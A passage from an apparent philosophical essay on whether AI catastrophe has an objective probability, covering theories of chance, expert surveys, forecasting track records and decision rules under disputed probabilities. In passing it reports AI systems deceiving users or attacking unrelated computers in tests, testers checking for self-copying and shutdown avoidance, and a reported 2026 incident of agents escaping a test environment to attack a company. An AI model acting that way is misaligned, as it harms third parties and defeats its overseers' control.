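Lewis wanted to explain chances without propensities. He compared possible systems of laws for the world's whole history, including its future. A good system is simple, strong (it covers many situations) and fits well (it gives a high probability to what actually happens). These virtues can conflict. A list of every coin toss in history would be strong but very long, whereas "each toss has a probability of one half" is short and fits fairly well. The best system balances these virtues best, and chances are the probabilities in its laws.

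On this theory, even an event that never happens can have a chance. If the best system contains laws like those of quantum mechanics, these laws and the history of the world so far should together imply a chance of catastrophe by 2100. But calculating it would require a description of the Earth down to its particles.

If the best system is deterministic, it may need no probabilities. Hoefer points out that on Lewis's theory there would then be no chances, even in lotteries. He considers this disastrous, because we know that lotteries and card games involve chances, whatever physicists discover about the fundamental laws.

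Meacham finds a counterexample to Lewis within physics. Classical statistical mechanics gives probabilities for events in a deterministic world. Let K be a rough description, such as "a glass of hot water with an ice cube in it", and let A be an outcome, such as the ice melting. Many exact arrangements of the particles are compatible with K, and each leads to one definite future. If m measures the volume of a set of arrangements, then

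probability of A relative to K = m(A and K) / m(K)

The ice melts in the vast majority of these arrangements. Meacham argues that such probabilities are chances, because they explain why ice melts and because it would be irrational to expect anything else.

If he is right, AI catastrophe could have a chance between 0 and 1 even in a deterministic world, but the value would depend on K. A description that mentions only the world's population and its computers might give a different chance from one that includes every AI company's plans. A description detailed enough to settle the outcome would give 0 or 1. None of these numbers is *the* chance of AI catastrophe, and nobody can calculate any of them.

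### Chances that need a stable pattern

Hoefer agrees with Lewis that chances depend on the pattern of actual events, but he thinks they exist whether or not determinism is true. Chances belong to set-ups that produce stable patterns of outcomes, such as lotteries, card games, radioactive decay and possibly his own attempts to catch the 9:37 train. He does not expect most propositions to have chances.

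He also denies that a chance disappears once the event is over. Suppose he tossed a fair coin yesterday and hasn't told you the result. He says the chance of heads is still one half, and that you can rationally bet on either side, as long as you don't let him choose which. This would help a defender of the strict chance grounding thesis with White's row of urns, because your chance of pointing at black balls would still be one half after your finger had stopped.

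Hoefer's theory does not help with AI catastrophe, because we know of no series of civilisations that built advanced AI and so have no pattern in which to find a chance. If the universe held millions of these civilisations, and AI destroyed a steady fifth of them, Hoefer could perhaps accept a chance of 20%. But we have never observed such a civilisation, so the minister couldn't learn the value. If she accepts his theory, she should be fairly confident that no number is the objective chance of catastrophe, and the principal principle will then constrain her credence very little.

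His theory is a better fit than the others for the chances that scientists and gamblers actually use, and it gives the least support to the idea that AI catastrophe has an objective chance. The other theories may allow it one, but that chance would be 0, 1, or impossible to find out. So the minister can't settle her credence by finding the chance, whichever theory is true.

### Chances without exact values

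Lewis's theory works neatly only if one system of laws is best. Luke Fenton-Glynn argues in *Imprecise Chance and the Best System Analysis* that our world has no single best system, because there is no uniquely correct way to measure simplicity, strength or fit, or to weigh them against each other. Several very good systems therefore tie for best, and they can assign different probabilities to the same high-level event. If one system implies 3% and another 6%, he would say the event's chance is imprecise, not that we don't know which figure is right.

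In *Imprecise Chance and Chance-Credence Coordination*, Fenton-Glynn proposes a principle for matching credences to imprecise chances, which implies that a person who knows that a chance is imprecise should have an imprecise credence. Joyce's ranges reflect what a person doesn't know about the chance, but the range in this credence would remain even if she knew everything about the chance. Carr's answer to Hájek and Smithson applies here too, since one could require only that the credence lie somewhere within the chance's range.

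The principle covers known chances, and the minister doesn't know this one. Suppose she is equally confident that the chance of catastrophe is the range from 1% to 3% and that it is the range from 5% to 20%. A natural extension of the principle would average the two lower ends and, separately, the two upper ends, giving her a credence from 3% to 11.5%. She would adopt the policy with the 2% threshold at either end of her credence, but she would still have to defend the two original ranges and her equal confidence in them.

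### What tests can count

Some events that might lead to a catastrophe can happen repeatedly. Testers can put an AI system through the same simulated task hundreds of times and count how often it breaks a rule or deceives its user. Companies and government testers published many such frequencies in 2026. Suppose a system attacks a computer that isn't part of its task in 30 of 100 runs, and further runs give similar results. Even on Hoefer's theory, we could then say that an attack has a chance of about 30% in that set-up.

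The chance is specific to that combination of system, task and safeguards. Companies replace their systems within months, and customers use them in ways that nobody has tested.

Even perfectly reliable frequencies would not be enough to determine a chance of catastrophe. Suppose each of two safeguards fails in 10% of runs. Both fail together in 1% of runs if the failures are independent, in 10% if the same weakness causes both, and in none if one always works when the other fails. Engineers can combine the failure rates of pumps and valves into an estimate for a whole reactor because they know how the parts are connected, but nobody has comparable knowledge of the world into which companies release AI.

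A frequency can also show that one step towards a catastrophe is nearly certain while giving almost no evidence about the next step. If a system does something dangerous once in 10,000 uses, and people use it a million times, we should expect about 100 dangerous actions. Whether any of them leads to a catastrophe depends on what other systems, companies and governments do afterwards. Testers can simulate parts of that response, but they can't measure how often a civilisation recovers after losing control of its AI, because they can't run that event repeatedly.

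### Bates's 1.6%

Forecasters have to rely on opinions for steps that nobody can test. In 2022 Alex Bates entered the essay *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* in a contest held by the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund whose own central estimate of the risk was 15%. The essay uses a narrower definition of catastrophe than the minister's, in which artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human abilities, gets out of control and permanently disempowers humanity. Its probabilities assume that someone invents AGI.

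Bates took six steps from a 2021 model by Joseph Carlsmith and asked people interested in AI risk how probable each was if the earlier ones had happened. Of the 42 who replied, 14 called themselves experts. The figures for the steps are averages he calculated from odds. "Aligned" systems are those that share our goals.

| Step, given the earlier ones | Everyone | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| People have strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% | 95.1% |
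| Aligned AGI is much harder to build than misaligned AGI that still looks attractive | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody deliberately gives AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| AGI gets inputs that let it do a lot of damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
| It goes on to disempower roughly all of humanity for good | 57.0% | 75.9% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| All six steps multiplied together | 18.7% | 29.6% |
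| Answer when he asked about the catastrophe directly | 23.2% | 39.1% |

Bates thought that multiplying averages hid how uncertain people were, so he built 5,000 artificial forecasts. For each, he picked one respondent's answer at random for each of the six steps and multiplied the answers. A single low answer makes the product low, and high answers can't make up for it because no probability is above 100%. About half the forecasts were below 3%, while about one in twenty was 50% or higher. Their arithmetic mean was about 9.6%. His headline figure of 1.6% is their geometric mean, again calculated from odds.

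He concluded that we probably live in a world where the risk is below 3%. This conclusion treats each artificial forecast as a possible world with its own objective risk. But the respondents reported credences, and the spread of those credences is not a distribution over possible objective chances. Ten people could report different credences for an event that has no objective chance, or all report the same credence for an event whose objective chance is different.

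Bates defended the idea with an example about houses. A buyer hears that local houses have a 10% risk of fire each year, then learns that the risk is 50% if a certain bad electrician did the wiring and 1% otherwise. Her own house's risk is therefore either 50% or 1%, and she will want to find out which. One reader replied that neither fires nor AI clearly involves objective chances, and that facts about the electrician are simply more evidence for revising a single credence. The reader was too quick to doubt objective chances of fire, since we could count the fires in houses that each electrician wired. But the reply is convincing about AI, because nobody has found a fact that divides possible futures into groups with known risks.

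Even if the artificial forecasts did represent possible chances, the minister would need their arithmetic mean. Suppose she has equal credence that the chance of catastrophe is 0.1% and that it is 20%. By the expected-chance rule, her credence in catastrophe should be

0.5 × 0.001 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.1005

or 10.05%. The geometric mean is

√(0.001 × 0.20) ≈ 0.014

or 1.4%. The invented policy shows why she can't use the second figure. Without the policy, she expects to lose 1 unit if the chance is 0.1% and 200 if it is 20%, an average of 100.5. With it, she expects to lose 10.5 or 110, an average of 60.25. She should clearly adopt it. If she used the geometric mean, she would compare a loss of about 14 without the policy to a loss of about 17 with it, and would reject it. The expected loss is proportional to the chance, so averaging the losses is the same as averaging the chances arithmetically.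 The geometric mean also drops to zero if she has even a little credence that the chance is zero, however high her other values are.

A forecaster who gives two hypotheses equal credence needs the arithmetic mean of her credences in catastrophe under each, even if the catastrophe has no objective chance. Suppose her credence in catastrophe is 0.1% if AI is easy to control and 20% if it is hard to control. The laws of probability then require an overall credence of 10.05%.

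Bates borrowed his method from Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord, who used it to study whether we are alone in the universe. If you are 50% confident that there are no other civilisations and 50% confident that there are a thousand, the mean number is 500, but you should still be 50% confident that we are alone. The mean is misleading there because the question was about the probability that there are no others, and the mean is a number of civilisations. Bates's forecasts are already probabilities, so averaging them answers the minister's question.

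The geometric mean of odds is easier to defend as a way of pooling different people's forecasts. But most of the artificial forecasts combine answers from several people, so they don't represent anyone's opinion. This matters if people who are pessimistic about one step tend to be pessimistic about the others. Suppose one person gives each of the six steps a probability of 20% and another gives each 90%. Their overall probabilities are about 0.006% and 53%, with an arithmetic mean of 26.6%. If we mix their answers at random, the average for each step is 55%, and the arithmetic mean of the overall probabilities is 0.55⁶, or about 2.8%.

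Bates acknowledged that his method is very sensitive to such correlations. When he instead multiplied each respondent's own answers, the arithmetic mean was about 17.3% and the geometric mean of odds about 2.3%. Mixing answers from different respondents lowered the arithmetic mean from 17.3% to 9.6%, and his choice of average lowered the result from 9.6% to 1.6%. If the minister assumes that someone will invent AGI, she should reject the hypothetical policy at 1.6% and adopt it at 9.6% or 17.3%.

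These objections don't undermine his advice about research. The experts and the other respondents disagreed mainly about whether AGI that could do a lot of damage would go on to disempower humanity, so he recommended studying that step. Evidence about it could change the minister's credence a lot, whether or not the catastrophe has an objective chance.

### Which probabilities define a catastrophe?

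If these figures are not chances, they might be estimates of evidential probability. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) compares chances and evidential probabilities to define existential catastrophe. One definition she considers is an event that destroys a large fraction of the expected value of humanity's future. Expected value depends on probabilities, so this definition is incomplete until we specify whether those are chances or evidential probabilities.

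She rejects the chances of fundamental physics. If physics is deterministic, the actual future has probability 1 at all times. The expected value of the future would then never fall, so even human extinction would not count as an existential catastrophe.

Greaves takes more seriously what she calls macrotheoretical chances, which appear in higher-level theories. A coin can have a chance of one half in everyday physics even if its particles obey deterministic laws. Greaves thinks our best theories of politics might likewise recognise a chance of all-out nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, which President Kennedy put at "somewhere between one out of three and even". But Kennedy had no theory that produced these figures, which look more like his credence. Greaves herself worries that it is unclear which level of description should supply the chances, since chemistry, biology, psychology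 and social science describe the world at different levels.

Evidential probabilities avoid that choice but create other difficulties. In Greaves's example, a dictatorship takes over the world and secretly uses advanced AI to make its rule permanent, and people find this out years later. If we simply update on the discovery, the expected value of the future falls sharply, so the discovery itself counts as the catastrophe. Greaves prefers to ask what the future would be like if the discovery happened, holding fixed everything the discovery could not cause. The discovery did not make the dictatorship permanent, so on this approach it is only bad news about a catastrophe that had already happened.

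Catastrophes that everyone already knows about also pose a problem. If a permanent takeover had happened in 2010, our evidence in 2023 would already include it, so updating on it again would not lower the expected value of the future. Greaves suggests we could judge it by the evidence people had before it happened.

She leans towards evidential probabilities, mainly because the choice of level complicates the use of chances, but she accepts that others could reasonably prefer chances. Evidential probabilities suit the minister, because her evidence can bear on AI catastrophe even if it has no objective chance. But they depend on the relations of evidential support that Ramsey doubted. Even if he was wrong, anyone who tells the minister that the probability is 1.6% or 17.3% still has to show that the evidence supports that figure.

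## How reliable estimates of AI catastrophe have proved

Since 2022, researchers have asked thousands of people how probable an AI catastrophe is. The typical answer has ranged from far below 1% to about 50%, depending on whom they asked and how they worded the question. Survey answers usually come without reasons, so the minister needs some other ground for trusting them, such as evidence that people like the respondents have forecast similar things well.

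### The main estimates

The Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022. According to the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, it ran from June to October, and its 169 participants were experts on various dangers and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range forecasts. The superforecasters' median probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38%, while the AI experts' median was 3%.

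In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute gathered 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. Eleven were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and the other eleven were concerned about the risk. The study defined a catastrophe as either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year. The sceptics' median probability of a catastrophe by 2100 was initially about 0.1%, and the concerned group's was about 25%. The institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* gives final medians of 0.12% for the sceptics and 20% for the concerned group.

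The largest samples come from AI Impacts, a project whose *FAQ* lists surveys of AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Its main question is how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", with no time limit. This covers more outcomes than the 2023 study did, because people could lose all power over their future and still be numerous and rich. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that 1,321 researchers answered this question in autumn 2023, with a median estimate of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.

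The newest round has replaced those figures. AI Impacts collected the answers in December 2024 but did not publish them until September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a report in the Hungarian business outlet Portfolio, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues in 2023, and analysed 1,580 responses. The median answer to the main question was 10% and the mean was 18.3%.

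The median doubled while the mean rose by only about two points. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% once half of them say 10% or more. Across three versions of the question, 51% gave such an answer in the latest round. The commentator Richard Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, gives the quartiles as 1%, 10% and 25%, and complains that the field can't agree on anything.

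The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports even more recent estimates, from the institute's standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters, surveyed from 19 May to 10 June 2026. It defines a catastrophe as AI directly causing the deaths of more than 10% of the world's people within five years. If AI progress by 2030 is slow, so that AI is only a capable assistant, the median expert puts the probability of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 2%. If progress is rapid, and AI matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks, the median is 10%.

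| Who answered, and when | Outcome | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| Sceptical group, 2023 (final) | Extinction or near-permanent collapse by 2100 | 0.12% |
| Concerned group, 2023 (final) | Extinction or near-permanent collapse by 2100 | 20% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment, no date | 5% |
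| AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment, no date | 10% |
| Expert panel, 2026, if progress is slow | More than 10% of people die within five years, by 2100 | 2% |
| Expert panel, 2026, if progress is rapid | More than 10% of people die within five years, by 2100 | 10% |

The table is weak evidence of a trend, because each row differs from its neighbours in the people, the outcome or both. Only the two AI Impacts rows report answers to the same question from similar people. The 2026 figures can't replace the tournament's figures for extinction, because a disaster could kill a tenth of humanity and leave billions alive. Each 2026 figure also assumes a particular speed of AI progress. A minister who is unsure how fast AI will advance would need a credence in each scenario to combine the figures.

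### Who answers

Asking a different group can produce a much higher median. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people attending a talk at Harvard gave a mean answer of 50.5% to a version of AI Impacts' question before the talk began. In February 2026, 59 people attending a summit on existential risk gave a median of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100. People who think a danger is serious are more likely to go to meetings about it, so these figures mostly reflect who attended.

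Interviews with insiders are also subject to selection bias. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech press report, covers a series of video interviews by the non-profit Palisade Research. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the probability of extinction at about one half, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts it at 10% or more. Palisade admits that it found its interviewees through its own contacts and that people with something to say were the most likely to agree to take part.

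AI Impacts avoids the worst of this by writing to everyone who published at certain venues, but only about a tenth of them replied in 2024. In a comment on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano worked out how much this could matter. If worried researchers are three times as likely to reply as others, and 40% of those who reply give the catastrophe at least a 10% chance, the true share among all researchers is only about 20%. The same assumption would cut the 51% in the latest round to about 26%, and the median would fall below 10%. Nobody knows whether the assumption is true. In 2023, AI Impacts found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates, which is reassuring, but it couldn't compare the opinions of those who replied with those of researchers who didn't.

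The survey could also be biased in the opposite direction. AI Impacts thinks it probably reaches too few researchers at the leading AI companies, because they now publish less at the venues it draws respondents from. Those researchers know the newest systems best, but their careers and shares depend on the technology, and it isn't obvious whether that would raise or lower their estimates.

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 language models from 33 developers answered AI Impacts' question. Their typical answer matched the latest median from human researchers. Models learn from text that includes published surveys and the arguments about them, so their answers probably repeat the human estimates and add little evidence for them.

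### How the question is put

Similar groups of people can give very different answers to questions that should have similar answers. In 2023, AI Impacts asked one group of researchers how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or disempowerment, and asked another group how likely "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" was to cause it. The second probability can't be higher than the first, because losing control is only one way AI advances could cause that outcome. Yet the median answer was 5% for the first question and 10% for the second. Naming a specific cause may have made the outcome easier to imagine.

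The public's estimates are far more sensitive to the format of the question. In a Forecasting Research Institute survey, members of the public gave a median probability of extinction of 5% when asked for a percentage, and 1 in 15 million when asked for odds and shown examples of very unlikely events. These answers differ by a factor of 750,000, so neither can reasonably be treated as the public's credence. Most respondents probably had no settled credence and based their answers on cues in the question.

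Experts do better, but their answers can also seem inconsistent, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes in reviewing such surveys. In AI Impacts' latest round, researchers thought there was an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. For automating every occupation, the date was 2098, 56 years later, though one would expect machines that can do every task to be able to do every job. The definitions differ a little, but AI Impacts can't fully explain the gap.

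The choice of question also changes how worried researchers appear. Portfolio mentions a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when they could answer in their own words. That is compatible with a median estimate of 10%, since a person can think a disaster has a 10% probability and still worry more about something happening now. But readers could get opposite impressions of what researchers think, depending on which figure a newspaper reported.

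Despite these effects, the answers still have some meaning, since somebody who says 10% is very probably more worried than somebody who says 0.1%. But the minister should ignore differences as small as that between 5% and 10%, because a change of wording can produce them.

### Calibration and scoring

A forecaster is well calibrated if events to which she gives a probability of 20% happen about 20% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Suppose Ann and Ben answer the same 20 questions. Ann says 80% for ten of them, and eight of those events happen. She says 20% for the other ten, and two happen. Ben says 50% every time, and ten of the 20 events happen. Both are perfectly calibrated, but Ben's forecasts don't show which events are more likely than others.

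The Brier score, which averages the squared differences between forecasts and outcomes, takes this into account. Lower scores are better. Ann misses by 0.2 on eight of every ten questions and by 0.8 on the other two:

Ann: (8 × 0.2² + 2 × 0.8²) / 10 = 0.16

Ben: 0.5² = 0.25

Cara agrees with Ann about which events are likely but is too confident, and says 90% and 10% where Ann says 80% and 20%:

Cara: (8 × 0.1² + 2 × 0.9²) / 10 = 0.17

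She is badly calibrated and still much more useful than Ben.

Calibration is a property of many forecasts, and extinction can happen only once. If a forecaster says 20%, no single outcome can show that 20% was right. We could still give her a Brier score, but the score would tell us very little. Imagine that humanity survives to 2100, and that a historian compares the sceptics' 0.12% with the concerned group's 20%. The penalties are about 0.0000014 and 0.04, which looks like a crushing win for the sceptics. But both groups thought survival was likely. If the historian began with equal credence in the two forecasts, her credence in the sceptics' should rise only to

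0.9988 / (0.9988 + 0.80) ≈ 0.56

If humanity doesn't survive, there will be no historian. This spoils the incentives as well as the evidence. Suppose a forecaster's real credence in extinction is q and she reports r. She suffers a penalty of r² if humanity survives and nothing otherwise, so her expected penalty is (1 − q)r². That is smallest when r = 0, whatever q is. A forecaster who cared only about her score would therefore say that extinction is impossible, even if she were 90% confident that it was coming. (A catastrophe that left survivors would at least leave somebody to keep score, though it would still be one event.)

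Researchers have tried paying forecasters for predicting what another skilled group will say. This encourages forecasters to think carefully about the other group's reasons, but it measures agreement rather than accuracy. The alternative is to score the same forecasters on their predictions about nearer-term events.

Even those events need exact definitions. The 2026 panel gave a 50% probability that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models. This resembled the forecast event but didn't count, because the models had already been released.

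### How the 2022 forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, events had settled 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the forecasts with what happened. Both groups had badly underestimated AI progress on four of these questions. Three concerned language models' scores on the standard tests MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (reading long passages). The fourth concerned when AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025.

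| What happened | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better every time, but the four results aren't independent, because they all reflect the same unexpectedly fast improvement in language models. Together they are closer to a single surprise, which would favour the experts' forecasts by perhaps 3 to 1. If they were independent, we could multiply the ratios between the two columns, and the evidence would favour the experts by about 65 to 1.

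Researchers outside the tournament have also been too slow to update their forecasts. In 2016, respondents to AI Impacts' survey expected an even chance of machines that beat people at every task by 2061. In the latest round, the date was 2042. It moved 19 years earlier in eight years, and almost all of the change came after 2022. People who can foresee that they will soon expect something earlier should expect it earlier now, so a long run of revisions in one direction suggests that these researchers have been learning too slowly.

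The climate questions give us reason to doubt that the experts' 3% for extinction is also better than the superforecasters' 0.38%. The median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the median superforecaster expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. For machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, experts expected 0.60 million tonnes a year and superforecasters 0.32 million, and the actual figure was 0.01 million. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, but were closer to the truth only in AI. Perhaps people who study a technology tend to expect more of it, and in AI that happened to be right.

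Across all resolved questions, superforecasters and experts in their own fields were almost equally accurate. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, about the distance from the 50th percentile to the 3rd. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy by about another standard deviation. But individual forecasters did not beat two crude rules, predicting no change and predicting that current trends would continue.

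The "no change" rule did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen. The same rule gives extinction a probability of zero. No one would be alive to see that forecast fail, so beating or losing to the rule is not evidence about extinction.

One aim of the tournament was to find out whether people who were good at short-range questions had different views about the long run. For every long-term risk the institute examined, the correlation between a participant's short-run accuracy and her estimate was close to zero. This gives some support to Narayanan and Kapoor's doubt that skill at one kind of forecast carries over to the other. But it is weak evidence that no relation exists. Thirty-eight questions give only a rough measure of skill, most of them had nothing to do with AI, and the participants were all fairly good, so a modest relation could easily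 have gone undetected.

The minister can still use the record to choose between sources. She has good reason to prefer the median estimate of many informed people to one person's estimate, and either to a poll of the public. She should lean towards the experts on how fast AI will improve, and perhaps expect it to improve faster than even they predict. But she can't tell from the record whether 0.38%, 3% or 20% is nearest to what the evidence supports.

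### Disagreements that evidence might settle

Some of the dispute is about how fast AI will advance, and time will settle that part. In one tournament question, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, while experts gave 9%. If sceptics think catastrophe is unlikely because they believe powerful AI is a century away, they ought to raise their estimates if progress is rapid.

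Participants in the 2023 study looked for questions of this kind, about events before 2030 that would do most to change their minds about catastrophe by 2100. One of the best they found was whether independent testers would conclude that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to one of their top questions to close only about one percentage point of the roughly twenty-point gap between the groups.

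This seems surprisingly little, but an example with invented numbers shows how it can happen. Suppose Carol, who is worried, gives the testers' finding a probability of 40%. Her credence in catastrophe would be 26% if they reported it and 16% if they didn't. Sam, a sceptic, gives the finding 10%, and would have a credence of 0.84% with it and 0.04% without it. Their present credences are then

Carol: 0.4 × 26% + 0.6 × 16% = 20%

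Sam: 0.1 × 0.84% + 0.9 × 0.04% = 0.12%

Sam takes the finding very seriously because it would multiply his credence by seven. He and Carol agree about which evidence matters, but they will still disagree once they have it, by 25 points if the testers report the finding and by 16 points if they don't.

Accidents may not separate the two sides either. On the 2026 panel, the median superforecaster gave a 70% probability that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and the median expert gave 62%. SMARTmania reports that in July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated test environment and about 700 of them attacked the company Hugging Face. A worried person will see this as a step towards losing control, while a sceptic can say that he always expected accidents, and that people noticed this one and will now take more care. Some of the panel explained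 their forecasts by arguing that warning events would lead governments to act before a catastrophe could kill a tenth of humanity.

The remaining disagreement is about how to reason from shared facts. The 2023 groups spent two months reading and answering each other's arguments, and neither changed its view much. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg 2025), the version published in the journal *Risk Analysis*, describes the exercise as exploring the limits of such collaboration. Each side understood the other's starting point but kept its own. The sceptics mostly started from the idea that extinction is very hard to bring about and that the world usually changes slowly. The worried participants started from the idea that people have never shared the world with anything more intelligent than themselves.

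The two groups were much closer about the distant future. The sceptics gave a median probability of 30%, and the worried group 40%, that AI would have severe effects within the next thousand years, such as a large fall in population, very low well-being or extinction. So the sceptics also thought AI could do serious harm, and much of the disagreement was about whether the worst would happen by 2100 and how bad it would be.

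## Choosing an action when the probability is disputed

The sceptics and the worried participants still disagreed after two months of argument, and the minister can't postpone every decision until they agree. Suppose she takes seriously every probability of catastrophe, p, from 0.1% to 25%, which is roughly where the two groups in the 2023 study began. Without the invented policy, her expected utility is −1,000p, which ranges from −1 to −250. With it, her expected utility is −10 − 500p, which ranges from −10.5 to −135. The policy has the higher expected utility only if p is above 2%, and her range includes values on both sides of that threshold.

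Decision theorists have proposed many rules for such cases, and the rules disagree about this policy.

| Rule | What the minister compares | No policy | Policy | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoint | Expected utility at the arithmetic mean of the endpoints, 12.55% | −125.5 | −72.75 | Adopt |
| Geometric mean | Expected utility at the geometric mean of the endpoints, 1.58% | −15.8 | −17.9 | Reject |
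| Maximin expected utility | Lowest expected utility in the range | −250 | −135 | Adopt |
| Maximax expected utility | Highest expected utility in the range | −1 | −10.5 | Reject |
| Hurwicz | Average of lowest and highest, with weight w on the lowest | −1 − 249w | −10.5 − 124.5w | Adopt if w is above about 0.076 |
| Minimax regret | Largest shortfall from the better option (smaller is better) | 115 | 9.5 | Adopt |
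| E-admissibility | Whether the option is best for some p in the range | Yes | Yes | Either |
| Maximality | Whether no single alternative is better for every p in the range | Yes | Yes | Either |

### Picking one number

The midpoint rule would be right if the minister had equal credence that the chance of catastrophe is 0.1% and that it is 25%, because her expected loss is proportional to the chance. But her range shows only which values her evidence leaves open, not how much credence she gives each one. The midpoint also depends entirely on the two most extreme estimates. If she left out the most worried forecasters, and the highest remaining estimate was 3%, the midpoint would fall to 1.55% and she would reject the policy.

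The geometric mean seems more natural for estimates that differ by a factor of 250, since doubling one endpoint and halving the other leaves it unchanged. However, it is very sensitive to the lowest estimate. No evidence about AI is good enough to tell 0.1% from 0.2%, yet if the bottom of the range were 0.2% instead of 0.1%, the geometric mean would be 2.24% and she should adopt the policy.

Elga objects that the midpoint rule defeats the purpose of having an imprecise credence. If your credence in a proposition runs from 10% to 80%, then under the midpoint rule you should pay at most $45 for a ticket worth $100 if the proposition is true. It is hard to see how evidence too thin to justify an exact probability could justify such an exact price.

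In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, Elga (2012) credits the philosopher Sarah Moss with finding another fault in the midpoint rule. Someone who follows it can bet in ways that fit no single probability function. Suppose AI could cause a catastrophe only through loss of control or misuse, but never both. The minister's set contains three functions. One gives loss of control 20% and misuse 0%, another gives the reverse, and the third gives both 0%. The midpoint for each cause is 10%, so the probability of a catastrophe from either cause should be 20%, but the midpoint for that is also 10%.

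### The worst case and the best

Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler derived the maximin rule in 1989 from axioms close to Anscombe and Aumann's. They kept completeness but required independence only when the options are mixed with one whose value doesn't depend on the uncertain events. The rule fits the usual choices from Ellsberg's urn, and it suits someone who wants a guarantee about her expected loss. With the policy, her expected loss can't exceed 135 units, provided p is no higher than 25%.

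The drawback is that the minister ignores everything below the top of the range. She would make the same choice whether p ranged from 0.1% to 25% or from 24% to 25%. She would also pay up to 125 units for a policy that halved the probability, even though the policy would be worth only half a unit if p were 0.1%.

Maximin expected utility differs from an older rule, due to the statistician Abraham Wald, which uses no probabilities and compares only the worst outcomes. Pettigrew (2021), in *Epistemic Risk and the Demands of Rationality*, discusses Wald's rule among rules for choosing without probabilities. The worst outcome is a catastrophe (−1,000) without the policy and a catastrophe plus the cost of the rules (−1,010) with it. So Wald's rule rejects the policy, and it would reject any costly precaution that might fail. "Prepare for the worst" can therefore support either choice, depending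 on whether "the worst" means the worst probability or the worst outcome.

Few people would defend maximax for decisions about extinction, but it shows that a range of probabilities doesn't by itself call for caution. The Hurwicz rule, named after the economist Leonid Hurwicz, allows for any mixture of pessimism and optimism. In this example it is equivalent to choosing a sharp credence, because both options have their lowest expected utility at 25% and their highest at 0.1%. A weight w on the worst case has the same effect as setting

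p = 0.25w + 0.001(1 − w)

and w = 0.076 gives p = 2%. A minister who follows the rule avoids stating a credence, but she then has to defend a weight that does the same work.

### Regret

Under minimax regret, she asks how much she could lose by choosing wrongly. The policy is worse than doing nothing by 9.5 units if p is 0.1%, and better by 115 if p is 25%. She adopts the policy because its largest regret is smaller. Unlike maximin, this rule takes account of what she gives up if the sceptics are right.

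But an option she would never choose can change her ranking of the others. Suppose a colleague suggests subsidising AI, which would bring benefits worth 112 units and double the probability of catastrophe. The expected utility of the subsidy is 112 − 2,000p. If p is 0.1%, the subsidy is best, and the policy falls short of it by 120.5 units and doing nothing by 111. If p is 25%, the policy is best, and doing nothing falls short of it by 115 units and the subsidy by 253. She should now do nothing, because its largest regret is 115, compared with 120.5 for the policy and 253 for the subsidy. Without her colleague's suggestion, she would have adopted the policy. It is hard to think of a reason she could give the public for this change of mind.

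### Rules that leave the choice open

E-admissibility and maximality don't force a choice that the evidence fails to support. With only two options they always agree, but with three or more they can differ. Troffaes (2018), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, compares them using a coin whose probability of heads is somewhere between 28% and 70%. Three of the options are enough to show the difference:

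- a sure payment of 2.35 units;
- a bet that pays 4 on tails and nothing on heads;
- a bet that pays 3 on heads and 2 on tails.

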